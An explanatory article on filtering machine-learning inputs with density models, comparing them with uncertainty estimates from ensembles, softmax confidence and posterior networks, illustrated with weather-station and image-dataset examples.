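# Filtering Inputs with Density Models Before a Machine-Learning Model Predicts

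## What an input filter does and what counts as a bad input

An input filter screens the inputs to a machine-learning model, called the task model, and blocks some before they reach it. The task model makes the predictions that users want, such as what object is in a photograph or whether it will rain. It learns from examples, called its training data, and engineers usually test its accuracy on more examples from the same source. High accuracy on this test gives no assurance about inputs from other sources. To catch such inputs, one family of filters estimates how probable each input is under the training data and blocks the improbable ones.

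Eric Jang's *Uncertainty* (2018), a tutorial on how predictions can be unreliable, illustrates the need for a filter with a neural network that predicts today's rainfall from a sequence of daily barometer readings. The readings are informative because air pressure often drops before rain. Jang then supposes that someone feeds the network the temperature of the sun, a string of zeros, or readings from a barometer that uses different units. The network still outputs a rainfall figure, because it only does arithmetic, which works on any numbers. The figure is probably meaningless, but it has the same form as a sound forecast, so anyone relying on it has no warning.

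A filter checks the readings before that arithmetic begins. It computes a single score for each incoming sequence, measuring how unusual the sequence is compared with the training data, and compares that score with a threshold the engineers set in advance. If the score is on the acceptable side, the readings pass unchanged to the task model, which makes its forecast. Otherwise, the filter rejects them and the task model doesn't run. The filter is called "task-agnostic" because it doesn't need the rainfall records or access to the predictor's inner workings. Jang prefers such a filter to estimating uncertainty from the task model's own predictions, mainly because the filter is easier to analyse separately.

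A system that filters inputs also has to handle the ones it rejects. *Toward automated quality control for hydro-meteorological weather station data* (Dietterich and Tematelewo, 2020) describes how this works at TAHMO, a network of more than 500 automatic weather stations in Africa. Quality control sits between the raw database and the one that customers use. A bad reading also produces a trouble ticket, which can send a technician to the station.

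### Kinds of bad input

A distribution describes how often a process produces each of its possible values. An in-distribution input comes from the same process as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) use a similar definition in *WAIC, but Why?*. The definition depends on an input's origin, which the filter cannot observe. For example, a barometer stuck at 1,013 millibars, an ordinary pressure at sea level, produces OOD readings that look normal one by one. Choi and colleagues admit that inferring a difference between two processes from a single sample seems ill-posed, but they add that the problem is common, since a service that answers anonymous users over the internet may get only one request from each.

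Some OOD inputs are malformed. Jang's three examples are the wrong quantity, empty data and the wrong units. Sensors also fail physically. At TAHMO, dirt covers the solar sensors, ants infest the equipment and wasps get into the wind gauges. Dietterich and Tematelewo note that new kinds of failure appear often. With corruption, the sensor works but the data is damaged afterward, as when a transmission drops part of a record or a program turns an image upside down.

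Other OOD inputs are valid data. The recording setup may have changed, as when a weather station moves from the coast to a hillside, or snow buries a thermometer, which then accurately measures the temperature of the snow. An input may show a kind of object that the training data lacked, such as a photograph of a leaf given to a classifier of freshwater insects. Someone may also craft an input to cause an error, sometimes with changes too small for a person to notice. Choi and colleagues count crafted inputs as part of the OOD problem and point out that an attacker can also target the filter by adjusting an input until the filter rates it as highly probable.

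A filter should clearly stop the string of zeros. The hillside station is a harder case because the relation between falling pressure and rain may hold there too, even though its readings are new.

### What simple rules can catch

Simple rules can catch much malformed data without a learned filter. A rule can require that a value be present, be a number and lie in a given range. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that Google built to detect anomalies in the data entering its machine-learning pipelines. Hundreds of product teams use the system on several petabytes of data a day. One difficulty the paper reports is that pipelines keep running when the data take an unexpected form, as in Jang's example. TensorFlow's guide to its data validation tool lists missing values and values outside the expected range among the common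 problems. According to the guide, the tool can examine a dataset and automatically write a schema, which describes what the data should look like.

*Obstacle Impact on Temperature and Wind*, a documentation page from WeatherXM, another network of weather stations, gives a barometer range of 540 to 1,100 millibars. This range excludes the zeros and the sun's surface temperature of about 5,800 kelvin. Whether it excludes a pressure reading in the wrong units depends on the unit. The rule rejects normal sea-level pressure in inches of mercury (about 30) and in pascals (about 101,000), but accepts it in millimetres of mercury (about 760), because 760 millibars is a normal pressure at an altitude of about 2,400 metres. A narrower range for each station would catch this error, provided that someone works out the ranges and keeps them up to date.

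Weather networks add rules that look across readings. Dietterich and Tematelewo list three:

- a step test, which limits the change from one reading to the next;
- a flatline test, which limits how many identical readings may follow each other, and so would catch the frozen barometer;
- a "buddy" test, which limits the difference between two identical sensors.

They credit such rules with being practical, easy to extend and usable without a model of the signal. They object that the rules have no unifying principle, are hard to maintain and treat each variable separately. The last problem is the most serious. Temperature and relative humidity have a strong negative correlation, so a pair of readings can be very odd even when each is well inside its range.

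Rules of this sort soon fail with images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. A photograph of a truck fits that description, but so do a photograph of a house number and pure noise. Turning the truck photograph upside down only changes the order of the numbers. Such inputs are bad because of how their numbers relate to one another, and these relations have to be learned from data because nobody can write them down by hand.

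A classifier could be trained to tell good inputs from bad ones, but it would need examples of both. Choi and colleagues consider this a severe flaw when anomalies are rare or invented by an adversary, and Dietterich and Tematelewo face the same shortage of bad examples with broken sensors. Good inputs are plentiful, so a density model is appealing because it learns from them alone. The rules are still needed alongside it, because a density model cannot score an input that has missing values or the wrong number of values unless its designers have provided for that.

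### Probability density

For a quantity that varies continuously, the probability of any exact value is zero, so statisticians work with a density, which is probability per unit of the quantity. To get a probability from a density $p(x)$ one has to add it up over a region $\Omega$:

$$P(\Omega) = \int_{\Omega} p(x)\,dx$$

A probability density is not itself a probability. If a coastal barometer's readings follow a bell curve with an average of 1,013 millibars and a standard deviation of 8, the density at the average is about 0.05 per millibar, so roughly 5% of readings fall within the one-millibar band around it. When the readings are converted to bars, which are a thousand times larger, the density at the same point becomes about 50, but a probability can't exceed 1. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) explain in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that the density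 a neural model assigns to a single input can't be interpreted as a probability either.

Densities are still useful for comparison. A reading of 965 millibars during a deep storm has a density about 66 million times lower than that of the average reading. For the mistaken 760, the factor is about $10^{217}$. Because densities can be so small, people work with their logarithm, the log-likelihood. In this example it is about −3 for the average reading, −21 for the storm reading and −503 for the reading in the wrong unit. A filter with any threshold between −21 and −503 would accept the storm reading and reject the mistaken one.

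Why should a low density count as evidence of a fault in the first place? Dietterich and Tematelewo set out the reasoning for sensors. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of readings that come from broken sensors, $p(x)$ the density of readings from working ones, and $u(x)$ the density of readings from broken ones. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{broken} \mid x) = \frac{\varepsilon\, u(x)}{\varepsilon\, u(x) + (1-\varepsilon)\, p(x)}$$

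Nobody knows $u(x)$, because broken sensors are rare and break in new ways. If one assumes that their readings spread evenly over the whole range, $u$ is a constant and the probability of a fault rises as $p(x)$ falls, so a threshold on the density of normal readings is equivalent to a threshold on the probability of a fault. Dietterich and Tematelewo call this assumption a hack and warn that it is hard to do well. It fails for the frozen barometer, whose readings all fall at the point where normal readings are densest.

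### Measuring a filter

A filter can let a bad input through or stop a good one. The false positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that it wrongly rejects. At a station that reports every five minutes, a 5% rate means losing about 14 good readings a day. These losses are unlikely to be random, because the good readings with the lowest density are the unusual ones, such as those from storms, which a forecaster may need most. A 2019 NeurIPS talk on TAHMO described an extra layer of statistics for this reason. The layer looks for extreme weather across neighbouring stations, and finding it may clear a sensor that earlier layers flagged.

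The false positive rate depends on the threshold, so researchers compare scores using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing one. It equals the chance that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random in-distribution input. Suppose that four good inputs have suspicion scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and three bad inputs have 4, 5 and 8. The bad input scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs of one good and one bad input, all except 4 against 6 and 5 against 6, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. A filter that rejects everything from 5 upwards catches two of the three bad inputs, with a false positive rate of one in four. Raising the threshold to 7 reduces the false positive rate to zero, but the filter then catches only one bad input. The AUROC is 0.83 in both cases. Random scores get an AUROC of 0.5 on average,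 and below 0.5, bad inputs tend to look more normal than good ones.

A filter with a high AUROC can still flag many normal inputs. Choi and colleagues fitted a density model to normal credit card transactions and tested it on 492 normal and 492 fraudulent ones. The AUROC was 0.946, but at the threshold that caught 95% of the frauds, the model also flagged 15.7% of the normal transactions. A classifier trained on examples of fraud did much better, with an AUROC of 0.991 and a false positive rate of 4.0%, though it had the advantage that the frauds in the test resembled those in its training data.

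The figure also applies only to the kind of bad input tested. In another of their experiments, a density model for small photographs separated them perfectly from random noise, with an AUROC of 1.00. It scored 0.506, about the same as guessing, when the bad inputs were the same photographs flipped top to bottom.

### From oil pipelines to image models

Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) addresses companies' reluctance to use neural networks when it was hard to show that a network would stay reliable in routine service. Bishop had presented a conference version in Amsterdam in September 1993. He identified novel inputs, ones that differ significantly from the training data, as an important source of error. The paper studies how the reliability of a network's outputs depends on the novelty of its inputs, and it tests a numerical measure of novelty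 on a system that monitors oil flow in pipelines. Later authors credit the paper with the proposal to estimate the density of the training inputs and make no prediction where it is low.

Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) took a similar approach in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*. They fitted a mixture of bell curves to the normal states of a system and used it to detect epileptic seizures in medical recordings.

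Simple densities like these model photographs poorly because a photograph consists of thousands of interdependent numbers. By the late 2010s, deep generative models, which are neural networks that learn the distribution of their training data, could handle images, and researchers returned to the old proposal. Nalisnick and colleagues mention a 2017 workshop panel that recommended it again, and they name filtering another model's inputs as a safety application.

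To test an input filter, researchers fit a density model to one public set of images and use another set as the bad inputs. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Netzer, Wang and colleagues, 2011) introduced SVHN, which has more than 600,000 images of digits from house numbers in Google Street View. CelebA has 202,599 photographs of the faces of 10,177 people (MMLAB, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*). Researchers also often use two sets of smaller images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (items of clothing).

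In 2018, Nalisnick et al. and Choi et al., working at the same time, both found that density models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images. The models should have easily rejected SVHN, because its house numbers look nothing like the frogs and trucks in CIFAR-10.

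## Filtering inputs compared with carrying uncertainty into predictions

Since density models can make this mistake, a system might do better without a separate filter. Jang's *Uncertainty* describes two ways to handle OOD inputs. Engineers can catch a bad input before it reaches the task model, or they can let the task model process everything and treat a strange prediction as a sign that the input was bad. With the string of zeros, the second option works only if the rainfall forecast looks strange, for example if it ranges from no rain to a flood.

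A forecast can only look odd in this way if the task model also outputs an uncertainty estimate. Several methods produce one, but uncertainty has different sources, and the estimate doesn't always include the chance that the input is bad.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the process that produces the data. Jang's barometer is imprecise, and the rainfall network has no record of yesterday's rain, so two days with the same readings can have different amounts of rain. Collecting more days of the same kind of data would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the right parameters for the model, and more data reduces it. For example, after ten tosses of a coin, it is hard to tell whether it is fair, which is epistemic uncertainty. Ten thousand tosses are enough to estimate the chance of heads to within about one percentage point, but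 the next toss is no easier to predict, because that uncertainty is aleatoric. Jang puts errors from OOD inputs in a third category.

Aleatoric uncertainty in an input carries over to the output. Jang's example is the model $y = 5x$. If $x$ varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, then $y$ varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 5. In general, multiplying a quantity by $a$ multiplies its variance, the square of the standard deviation, by $a^2$:

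$$\mathrm{Var}(ax) = a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)$$

Scientists do this calculation routinely with measurements, and a model with several inputs needs only a longer version of it.

The calculation is not useful when the input is invalid. Suppose a barometer has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 millibar and the pressure is 1,013 millibars. The model $y = 5x$ then gives 5,065, with a standard deviation of 5. If the barometer reports in millimetres of mercury instead, $x$ is 760 and the model gives 3,800, again with a standard deviation of about 5. This answer is wrong by 1,265, or 253 times the stated standard deviation, which accounts only for the barometer's random error and not for the wrong unit. JCGM (2008), a joint committee of international measurement bodies, explains in its guide to measurement uncertainty that an unrecognised systematic effect adds to the error of a result but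 cannot be included when evaluating its uncertainty.

The formula $y = 5x$ is the same for every $x$, but a neural network learns its formula only from inputs like the training data. *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg, 2022) points out that networks generally extrapolate arbitrarily beyond those inputs. If a network also outputs its own uncertainty, that estimate becomes arbitrary there too.

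### The case for a separate filter

Choi and colleagues argue for deciding whether an input is valid before considering the prediction. They want to determine "whether x should be fed into p(y|x) at all", where $p(y|x)$ is the task model's probability of each answer $y$ given an input $x$. Most work on uncertainty is instead about how far to trust $p(y|x)$ for a given $x$.

This separation has practical benefits. Because the filter is task-agnostic, engineers can fit it to inputs without recorded answers. They can also test it alone by counting its mistakes on known good and bad inputs, and they don't have to repeat the test when they replace the task model. If the same pressure readings feed a rain forecast and a storm warning, one filter can protect both. Choi and colleagues add that a prediction's uncertainty is easier to interpret when a separate component accounts for the part that comes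 from OOD inputs.

Their strongest argument is that a task model may throw away the information needed to recognise a bad input. They imagine a classifier that sorts images into two classes perfectly by looking only at the first pixel. Suppose, for example, that this pixel is black in every photograph of a cat and white in every photograph of a dog. On test photographs from the same source, the classifier is always right and always confident. It is just as confident that a house number or random noise is a cat if the first pixel is black.

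This classifier uses only three of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image, so no score computed from its output can separate the house number from a cat image with the same three values. Training five such classifiers and comparing their outputs would not help if all five learned the same shortcut. A density model fitted to whole images uses all 3,072 numbers, so it at least has the information needed to separate the two images.

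Choi and colleagues call this example contrived, but it also shows a weakness of filters. The classifier would correctly label a photograph that has a black first pixel and shows a cat in an unfamiliar setting, but a filter might block it. In their experiments, a score computed from several density models, without any labels, did better on most tests than two detectors that depend on a classification task. A plain log-likelihood would not have been enough, given the results on SVHN.

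### Detecting bad inputs from a classifier's confidence

The simplest rival to a filter uses a number that most classifiers already compute. For each class $k$, a neural classifier produces a number $z_k$, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* as a baseline for detecting both wrong answers and OOD inputs. The detector flags an input if its MSP is below a threshold.

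Softmax can exaggerate confidence because it uses an exponential. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the top probability to about 87% without changing the order of the classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed images of random noise to a small network trained on MNIST digits, and it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

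Taken at face value, the 91% would mean that the noise was almost certainly a digit. The MSP still detected this noise fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually got an even higher probability. It did worse on typeset letters, with an AUROC of 0.85 and an average MSP of 92%. Both results come from a small network from 2016, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that simple scores like the MSP still tend to match the best detectors of this kind, even on harder tests.

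### Comparing several task models

A single network's confidence gives no sign of whether another network, trained on the same data, would have answered differently. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, measure this by training several. Their recipe starts five networks from different random parameters and trains each on the full training set, in a different random order. For a new input, it averages the probabilities from all $M$ networks:

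$$p(y|x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y|x)$$

Suppose that five networks must decide whether a digit is a 3 or an 8. Three of them give 95% to the 3, and the other two give 95% to the 8. The average is 59% for the 3, so the ensemble is unsure even though every member is confident. The average would also be 59% if each network gave 59% to the 3, but then the networks would agree that the digit is ambiguous. Li and colleagues write out the standard way to tell these cases apart. It uses entropy, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when the probability is evenly spread:

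$$\text{entropy of the average} = \text{average entropy} + \text{disagreement}$$

The average entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty. The total is 0.98 bits in both examples. Disagreement accounts for 0.69 bits of it when the networks split three to two, and for none of it when they all give 59%.

The method works for quantities too. Each network then predicts an average $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and the ensemble's variance is

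$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2\right) - \mu_*^2$$

where $\mu_*$ is the average of the $\mu_m$. If five rainfall networks predict 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 millimetres, each with a variance of 1, the ensemble predicts 6 with a variance of 9. Disagreement contributes 8 of the 9.

To see whether disagreement reveals unfamiliar inputs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on MNIST digits and tested them on letters. The entropy of the predictions for letters rose as they added networks, and it rose much faster than with dropout, which imitates an ensemble with less computation by randomly switching off parts of one network. The networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. An ensemble can easily miss an OOD input that closely resembles a known class, because every network is likely to predict that class. Ensembles also multiply the computation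 needed to train and run the task model, but they improve its accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five.

### Using a density to widen the prediction

Other methods keep a density model but use it inside the task model, where a low density makes the prediction less certain and doesn't block the input. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, do this for classifiers. Their network first compresses the input $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, six by default. It then uses a separate density model for each class $c$ to compute how common $z$ is among training examples of that class. Multiplying this density by $N_c$, the number of training examples in the class, gives a pseudo-count:

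$$\beta_c = N_c \cdot P(z|c)$$

The pseudo-count acts as the number of training examples of class $c$ at $z$. The network adds 1 to the pseudo-count of every class and divides each result by their total to get the class probabilities. If all the pseudo-counts are near zero, each result is close to 1, so every class gets nearly the same probability.

*Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey of related methods, illustrates this approach with a clear input, an ambiguous one and an out-of-distribution (OOD) one. The table shows a worked example with three such inputs and made-up densities, for a classifier of the digits 0, 6 and 7 trained on 1,000 examples of each.

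| Input | Density for 0, 6, 7 | Pseudo-counts | Probabilities | Total count, with the added ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 7 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 500 | 0.2%, 0.2%, 99.6% | 503 |
| A digit that could be 0 or 6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0 | 200, 200, 0 | 49.9%, 49.9%, 0.2% | 403 |
| A photograph of a shoe | 0, 0, 0.0001 | 0, 0, 0.1 | 32%, 32%, 35% | 3.1 |

The ambiguous digit and the shoe both have a low top probability. The digit's class is unclear, but it is a familiar input, so its total count is much higher than that of the shoe, which is unfamiliar. The total count can't be high everywhere, because each density must integrate to 1 over all values of $z$. A class with 1,000 examples therefore has 1,000 pseudo-counts to distribute, and most of them go where the training data is.

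Charpentier and colleagues tested the Posterior Network on a typical malformed input, images with pixel values from 0 to 255 given to a classifier that expects 0 to 1. They measured detection with the area under the precision-recall curve, which has a maximum of 100. With one CIFAR-10 classifier, the Posterior Network scored 100 on rescaled SVHN images, and dropout scored 47 at best. This result is weak evidence for the density model, since a simple range check would also have caught nearly all of these images. On SVHN images with the right scale, the results depended on the classifier's architecture. With one architecture, the Posterior Network scored 80 and dropout scored 54, while with another they tied at 73. *Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021) later extended the approach to amounts and counts, so it could also be used for predicting rainfall.

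Park and Blei (2024), in *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*, tie the width of a prediction to density more directly. They require the variance of the model's output to be proportional to the "energy" of the input, which is minus the logarithm of its density, up to a constant. They got the idea from Bayesian linear regression, a method that fits a straight line and keeps track of how uncertain its slope is. For a single input, measured from its average, and with a weak prior, their formula for the variance of a prediction reduces to

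$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{d^2}{N}\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in $y$, $N$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the distance of the input from its average, in standard deviations. The $\sigma^2$ term is aleatoric and the $d^2$ term is epistemic. Suppose the coastal station's model has 100 training examples. The storm reading of 965 millibars is 6 standard deviations from the average, and the standard deviation of its prediction is 17% larger than for an average reading. The mistaken reading of 760 millibars is nearly 32 standard deviations away, and the standard deviation of its prediction is 3.3 times as large as for an average reading.

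Neural networks don't behave this way by themselves, so Park and Blei build the rule into their layers. Each layer fits a bell-shaped density to its own inputs $h$ and adds random noise to its outputs:

$$f_j(h) = w_j \cdot h + \epsilon_j\sqrt{E(h)} + \eta_j$$

The first term is the ordinary output of unit $j$, with weights $w_j$. The second is noise that grows with the energy $E(h)$, and the third is noise of fixed size. Running the network several times on an improbable input therefore gives a wide spread of answers. In a small demonstration with a gap in the middle of the training data, Park and Blei's method gave less certain predictions inside the gap, while the other methods they tried gave overconfident ones.

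Segonne and colleagues use a density during training to create artificial inputs just outside the region covered by the training data. They copy training inputs and move the copies step by step towards lower density. After the network has learned its average predictions, they train its variance to approach a preset, large value at these artificial inputs. In their experiments, artificial inputs close to the training data were enough to make the network uncertain further out as well.

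All these methods depend on an accurate density model. If the model assigns higher probability to images of house numbers than to the training images, the resulting prediction will be narrow when it should be wide. Charpentier and colleagues reduce this risk by fitting the density to a few numbers that a network computes for the classification task. However, the density model then receives only the information the network keeps. If the network uses only the first pixel, the density model cannot detect anything unusual in the rest of the image.

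### Why output uncertainty can miss unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues argue that detectors based on a classifier's outputs measure the wrong kind of uncertainty. The outputs reflect uncertainty about which known label to assign, which Li and colleagues call label uncertainty, rather than OOD uncertainty, which is about whether the input came from the training distribution. In a more realistic version of the first-pixel example, a classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane if it has the features that separate the two animals.

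Label uncertainty can be high for familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs and compared them with images of classes that ImageNet lacks. The output-based scores barely separated the two groups, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

Label uncertainty can also be low for unfamiliar inputs. Every output-based score did about as well as guessing on pictures of striped textures, which are not an ImageNet class. Li and colleagues then tested 14 image classifiers on a range of OOD data. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar images, the scores also accepted more than 60% of the OOD images on average. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 90% of the examples from two other datasets, but one of those datasets poses the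 same kind of question, so the model's confidence there may be justified.

Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty does not avoid these problems. It should be high wherever the model lacks data, but it shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, because fewer parameter values fit the data. OOD inputs still exist however large the training set is. For example, a house number would still be unfamiliar to a model trained on a million more photographs of frogs and trucks. To illustrate this, they trained a final layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated its epistemic uncertainty with an approximate Bayesian method. As they added training data, OOD detection got worse and approached that of a layer with no epistemic uncertainty.

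The formula for linear regression shows how large the effect can be. With 100 training examples, the reading in the wrong unit made the prediction 3.3 times as uncertain as usual. With 10,000, the factor is only 1.05, so the forecast looks almost normal. The extra data leaves little uncertainty about the fitted line, but the line can't show that 760 is in the wrong unit. A density model avoids this problem in this example because the log-likelihood of the reading stays near −503 with any amount of data. More data only makes the estimated density more exact.

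The same problem can affect the Posterior Network. If each class in the table had a million training examples and the densities stayed the same, the shoe would have a pseudo-count of 100 for the digit 7, and the network would be 98% sure of that answer. But the shoe's total count would still be thousands of times lower than those of the two digits. Li and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest against using the width of a prediction as a warning in itself. A detector that only ranks inputs by their epistemic uncertainty could still work as the training set grew, provided that its threshold moved too. Ranking them by total uncertainty would eventually fail, because aleatoric differences between inputs would determine the order.

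One might also train the task model to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs by showing it examples of them. When Li and colleagues tried this with a CIFAR-10 classifier, detection improved on most of their tests with new classes. But the classifier's accuracy fell on familiar images, and it fell by more than 10% on altered versions of them. A separate filter leaves the task model unchanged, but Li and colleagues don't recommend a density-based filter either, because they have other objections to density models.

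### Replies in favour of uncertain predictions

A filter turns a continuous score into a yes or a no. Suppose the coastal station rejects readings with a log-likelihood below −21.5. A reading of 965 millibars scores −21.0 and gets a forecast, while a reading of 964 scores −21.8 and gets none. The two readings differ by less than the error of many barometers, and their forecasts would have been nearly identical. With graded uncertainty, the forecast for 964 would be very slightly wider than the one for 965, and a user could still act on it.

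The same applies to the station that has moved from the coast to a hillside. Li and colleagues note that many applications need a model to cope with mild changes, such as medical images from another hospital, and that flagging such inputs is not enough. A hard filter prevents the task model from making any prediction on them. But an automatic system often has to decide whether to act, and then it needs a cut-off however the uncertainty is estimated. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues evaluate ensembles by keeping only the predictions above a confidence threshold, and suggest passing the others to a person or a simpler model. Engineers could also soften a filter by sending its score along with the prediction instead of blocking the input.

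Ambiguous but familiar inputs are a more serious problem for relying on a filter alone. A handwritten digit halfway between a 0 and a 6 comes from the same process as the training data, so a filter should accept it, but the classifier will be wrong about half the time on such digits. Output uncertainty catches these cases. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how well the MSP separated right from wrong answers on ordinary test images, all of which a perfect filter would accept. The AUROC was 0.97 for MNIST and 0.93 for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, their classifier got 21% of the images wrong, and the AUROC was 0.87.

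A system can use both safeguards by filtering inputs first and then having the task model output its uncertainty about those that pass. Jang similarly recommends confidence thresholds or ensembles for epistemic uncertainty, and reserves the task-agnostic filter for malformed inputs.

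## How a density model scores an input

Computing the log-likelihood of a single measurement takes a few lines of arithmetic. For a photograph, it takes a neural network, but several of the networks researchers use repeat the same arithmetic on a larger scale.

### A filter for one barometer

Take the coastal barometer's bell curve again, with an average of 1,013 millibars but a standard deviation of 10 instead of 8. The log-likelihood of a reading $x$ is then

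$$\log p(x) = -\log\left(10\sqrt{2\pi}\right) - \frac{(x - 1013)^2}{2 \cdot 10^2}$$

The first term is about −3.2 for every reading. The second is zero at the average and falls with the square of the distance from it. A reading of 1,013 therefore scores −3.2, and a storm reading of 980 scores −8.7. If a technician installs a barometer that reports in inches of mercury, it gives the average pressure as 29.9. That reading is 98 standard deviations below the average and scores about −4,836, so any sensible threshold rejects it.

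The bell curve has two parameters, the average and the standard deviation. Engineers usually choose a model's parameters by maximum likelihood, which means making the average log-likelihood of the training inputs as high as possible. For a bell curve, this gives the average and standard deviation of the training readings. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) warn in *Machine Learning*, a review for physicists, that the rule has a bad solution when the model is very flexible. Such a model can put all its probability on the exact training inputs, and as a filter it would then reject every new input. Engineers therefore limit the model's flexibility or stop training early, and they check the log-likelihood on good inputs kept out of training.

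### Several measurements and several bell curves

With two measurements, a bell curve can also represent how they vary together. Suppose that temperature and humidity have a correlation $r$ of −0.8. On a hot, dry afternoon, the temperature is two standard deviations above its average and the humidity two below. A broken humidity sensor might report two above instead. Range rules cannot separate these two pairs, but the density can, because it depends on the Mahalanobis distance $d$, which takes the correlation into account. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two measurements in standard deviations from their averages, then

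$$d^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2r z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1 - r^2}, \qquad \log p(x) = \text{constant} - \frac{d^2}{2}$$

$d^2$ is 4.4 for the dry afternoon and 40 for the broken sensor, so the density is about 50 million times lower for the broken sensor. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) call this distance one of the most basic approaches to anomaly detection.

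A single bell curve has only one peak, so it fits poorly when the data has two. For example, a filter might cover two stations, one at the coast and one on a plateau where the pressure averages 850 millibars. A single bell curve fitted to both stations' readings has its peak at 931.5 millibars, a pressure that neither station reports. It gives that pressure a log-likelihood of −5.3, higher than the −5.8 it gives a normal day at the coast.

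A Gaussian mixture avoids this by adding several bell curves with weights $w_k$:

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

where $\mathcal{N}(x; \mu, \sigma^2)$ is the density of a bell curve with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. With one curve for each station, the normal coastal reading scores −3.9 and the impossible one −36. The score is exact, and computing it takes only $K$ small calculations. The difficulty is in the fitting, since someone has to choose the number of curves. Ruff and colleagues mention predictive maintenance as a use, where each curve can represent a typical state of a machine.

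A kernel density estimator needs no such choice because it places a small bell curve, called a kernel, on every training input $x_i$ and averages them:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{N}(x;\, x_i, h^2)$$

Only the width $h$ has to be fitted. Narrow kernels leave gaps between the training inputs, and wide ones blur the data. The estimator has to store the whole training set and compare each new input with all of it. A station that reports every five minutes produces about 105,000 readings a year, so scoring one reading against a year of data takes about 105,000 small calculations. These are fast when each input is a single number but much slower when inputs are long.

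Ruff and colleagues illustrate these models with 1,000 points arranged in two crescents, one large and one small. A single bell curve fits them only with an ellipse. The kernel estimator follows the crescents more closely, but its single width cannot suit both sizes, so the fit is too blurred.

### Why kernels fail on raw images

A kernel estimator works only if new inputs have training inputs nearby. If each of two measurements is divided into ten ranges, there are 100 combinations, and a year of readings averages about 1,000 per combination. A small colour image contains 3,072 numbers. Even if each is only "dark" or "light", there are about $10^{925}$ combinations, far too many for the images in CIFAR-10 to cover. Ruff and colleagues give the general rule, known as the curse of dimensionality, that the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of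 measurements.

Points with thousands of dimensions tend to be far apart, even when they come from the same source. For example, if 50,000 training points and one new point each consist of 3,072 independent draws from a standard bell curve, the new point is typically about 78 away from a training point and still about 75 away from the nearest one. Narrow kernels give the new point almost no density, so the filter rejects it even though it is an ordinary input. Kernels wide enough to reach it barely distinguish the nearest training point from the rest. The problem is less extreme for photographs because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, but it remains.

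The distance between two images' pixel values is also a poor measure of their similarity. In an example from Ruff and colleagues, a white cat is closer in pixel values to a dog with similar fur than to other cats. Kernels may work better on a short list of features than on raw pixels. Researchers score the pixels themselves with models that learn how pixel values in an image depend on one another.

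### Autoregressive models

An autoregressive model breaks a long input into a series of small predictions. By the chain rule of probability, the density of a list of $D$ numbers is the density of the first, times the density of the second given the first, and so on. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Suppose the station reports 995 millibars one day and 1,030 the next. The barometer's bell curve scores each reading separately and gives ordinary scores of −4.8 and −4.7. A model that has learned how slowly pressure changes might predict 997 for the second day, with a standard deviation of 5. The second reading then scores −24, so the total for the two days falls from about −10 to −29. The model has learned something like the step test from the training data, without anyone having to set a limit.

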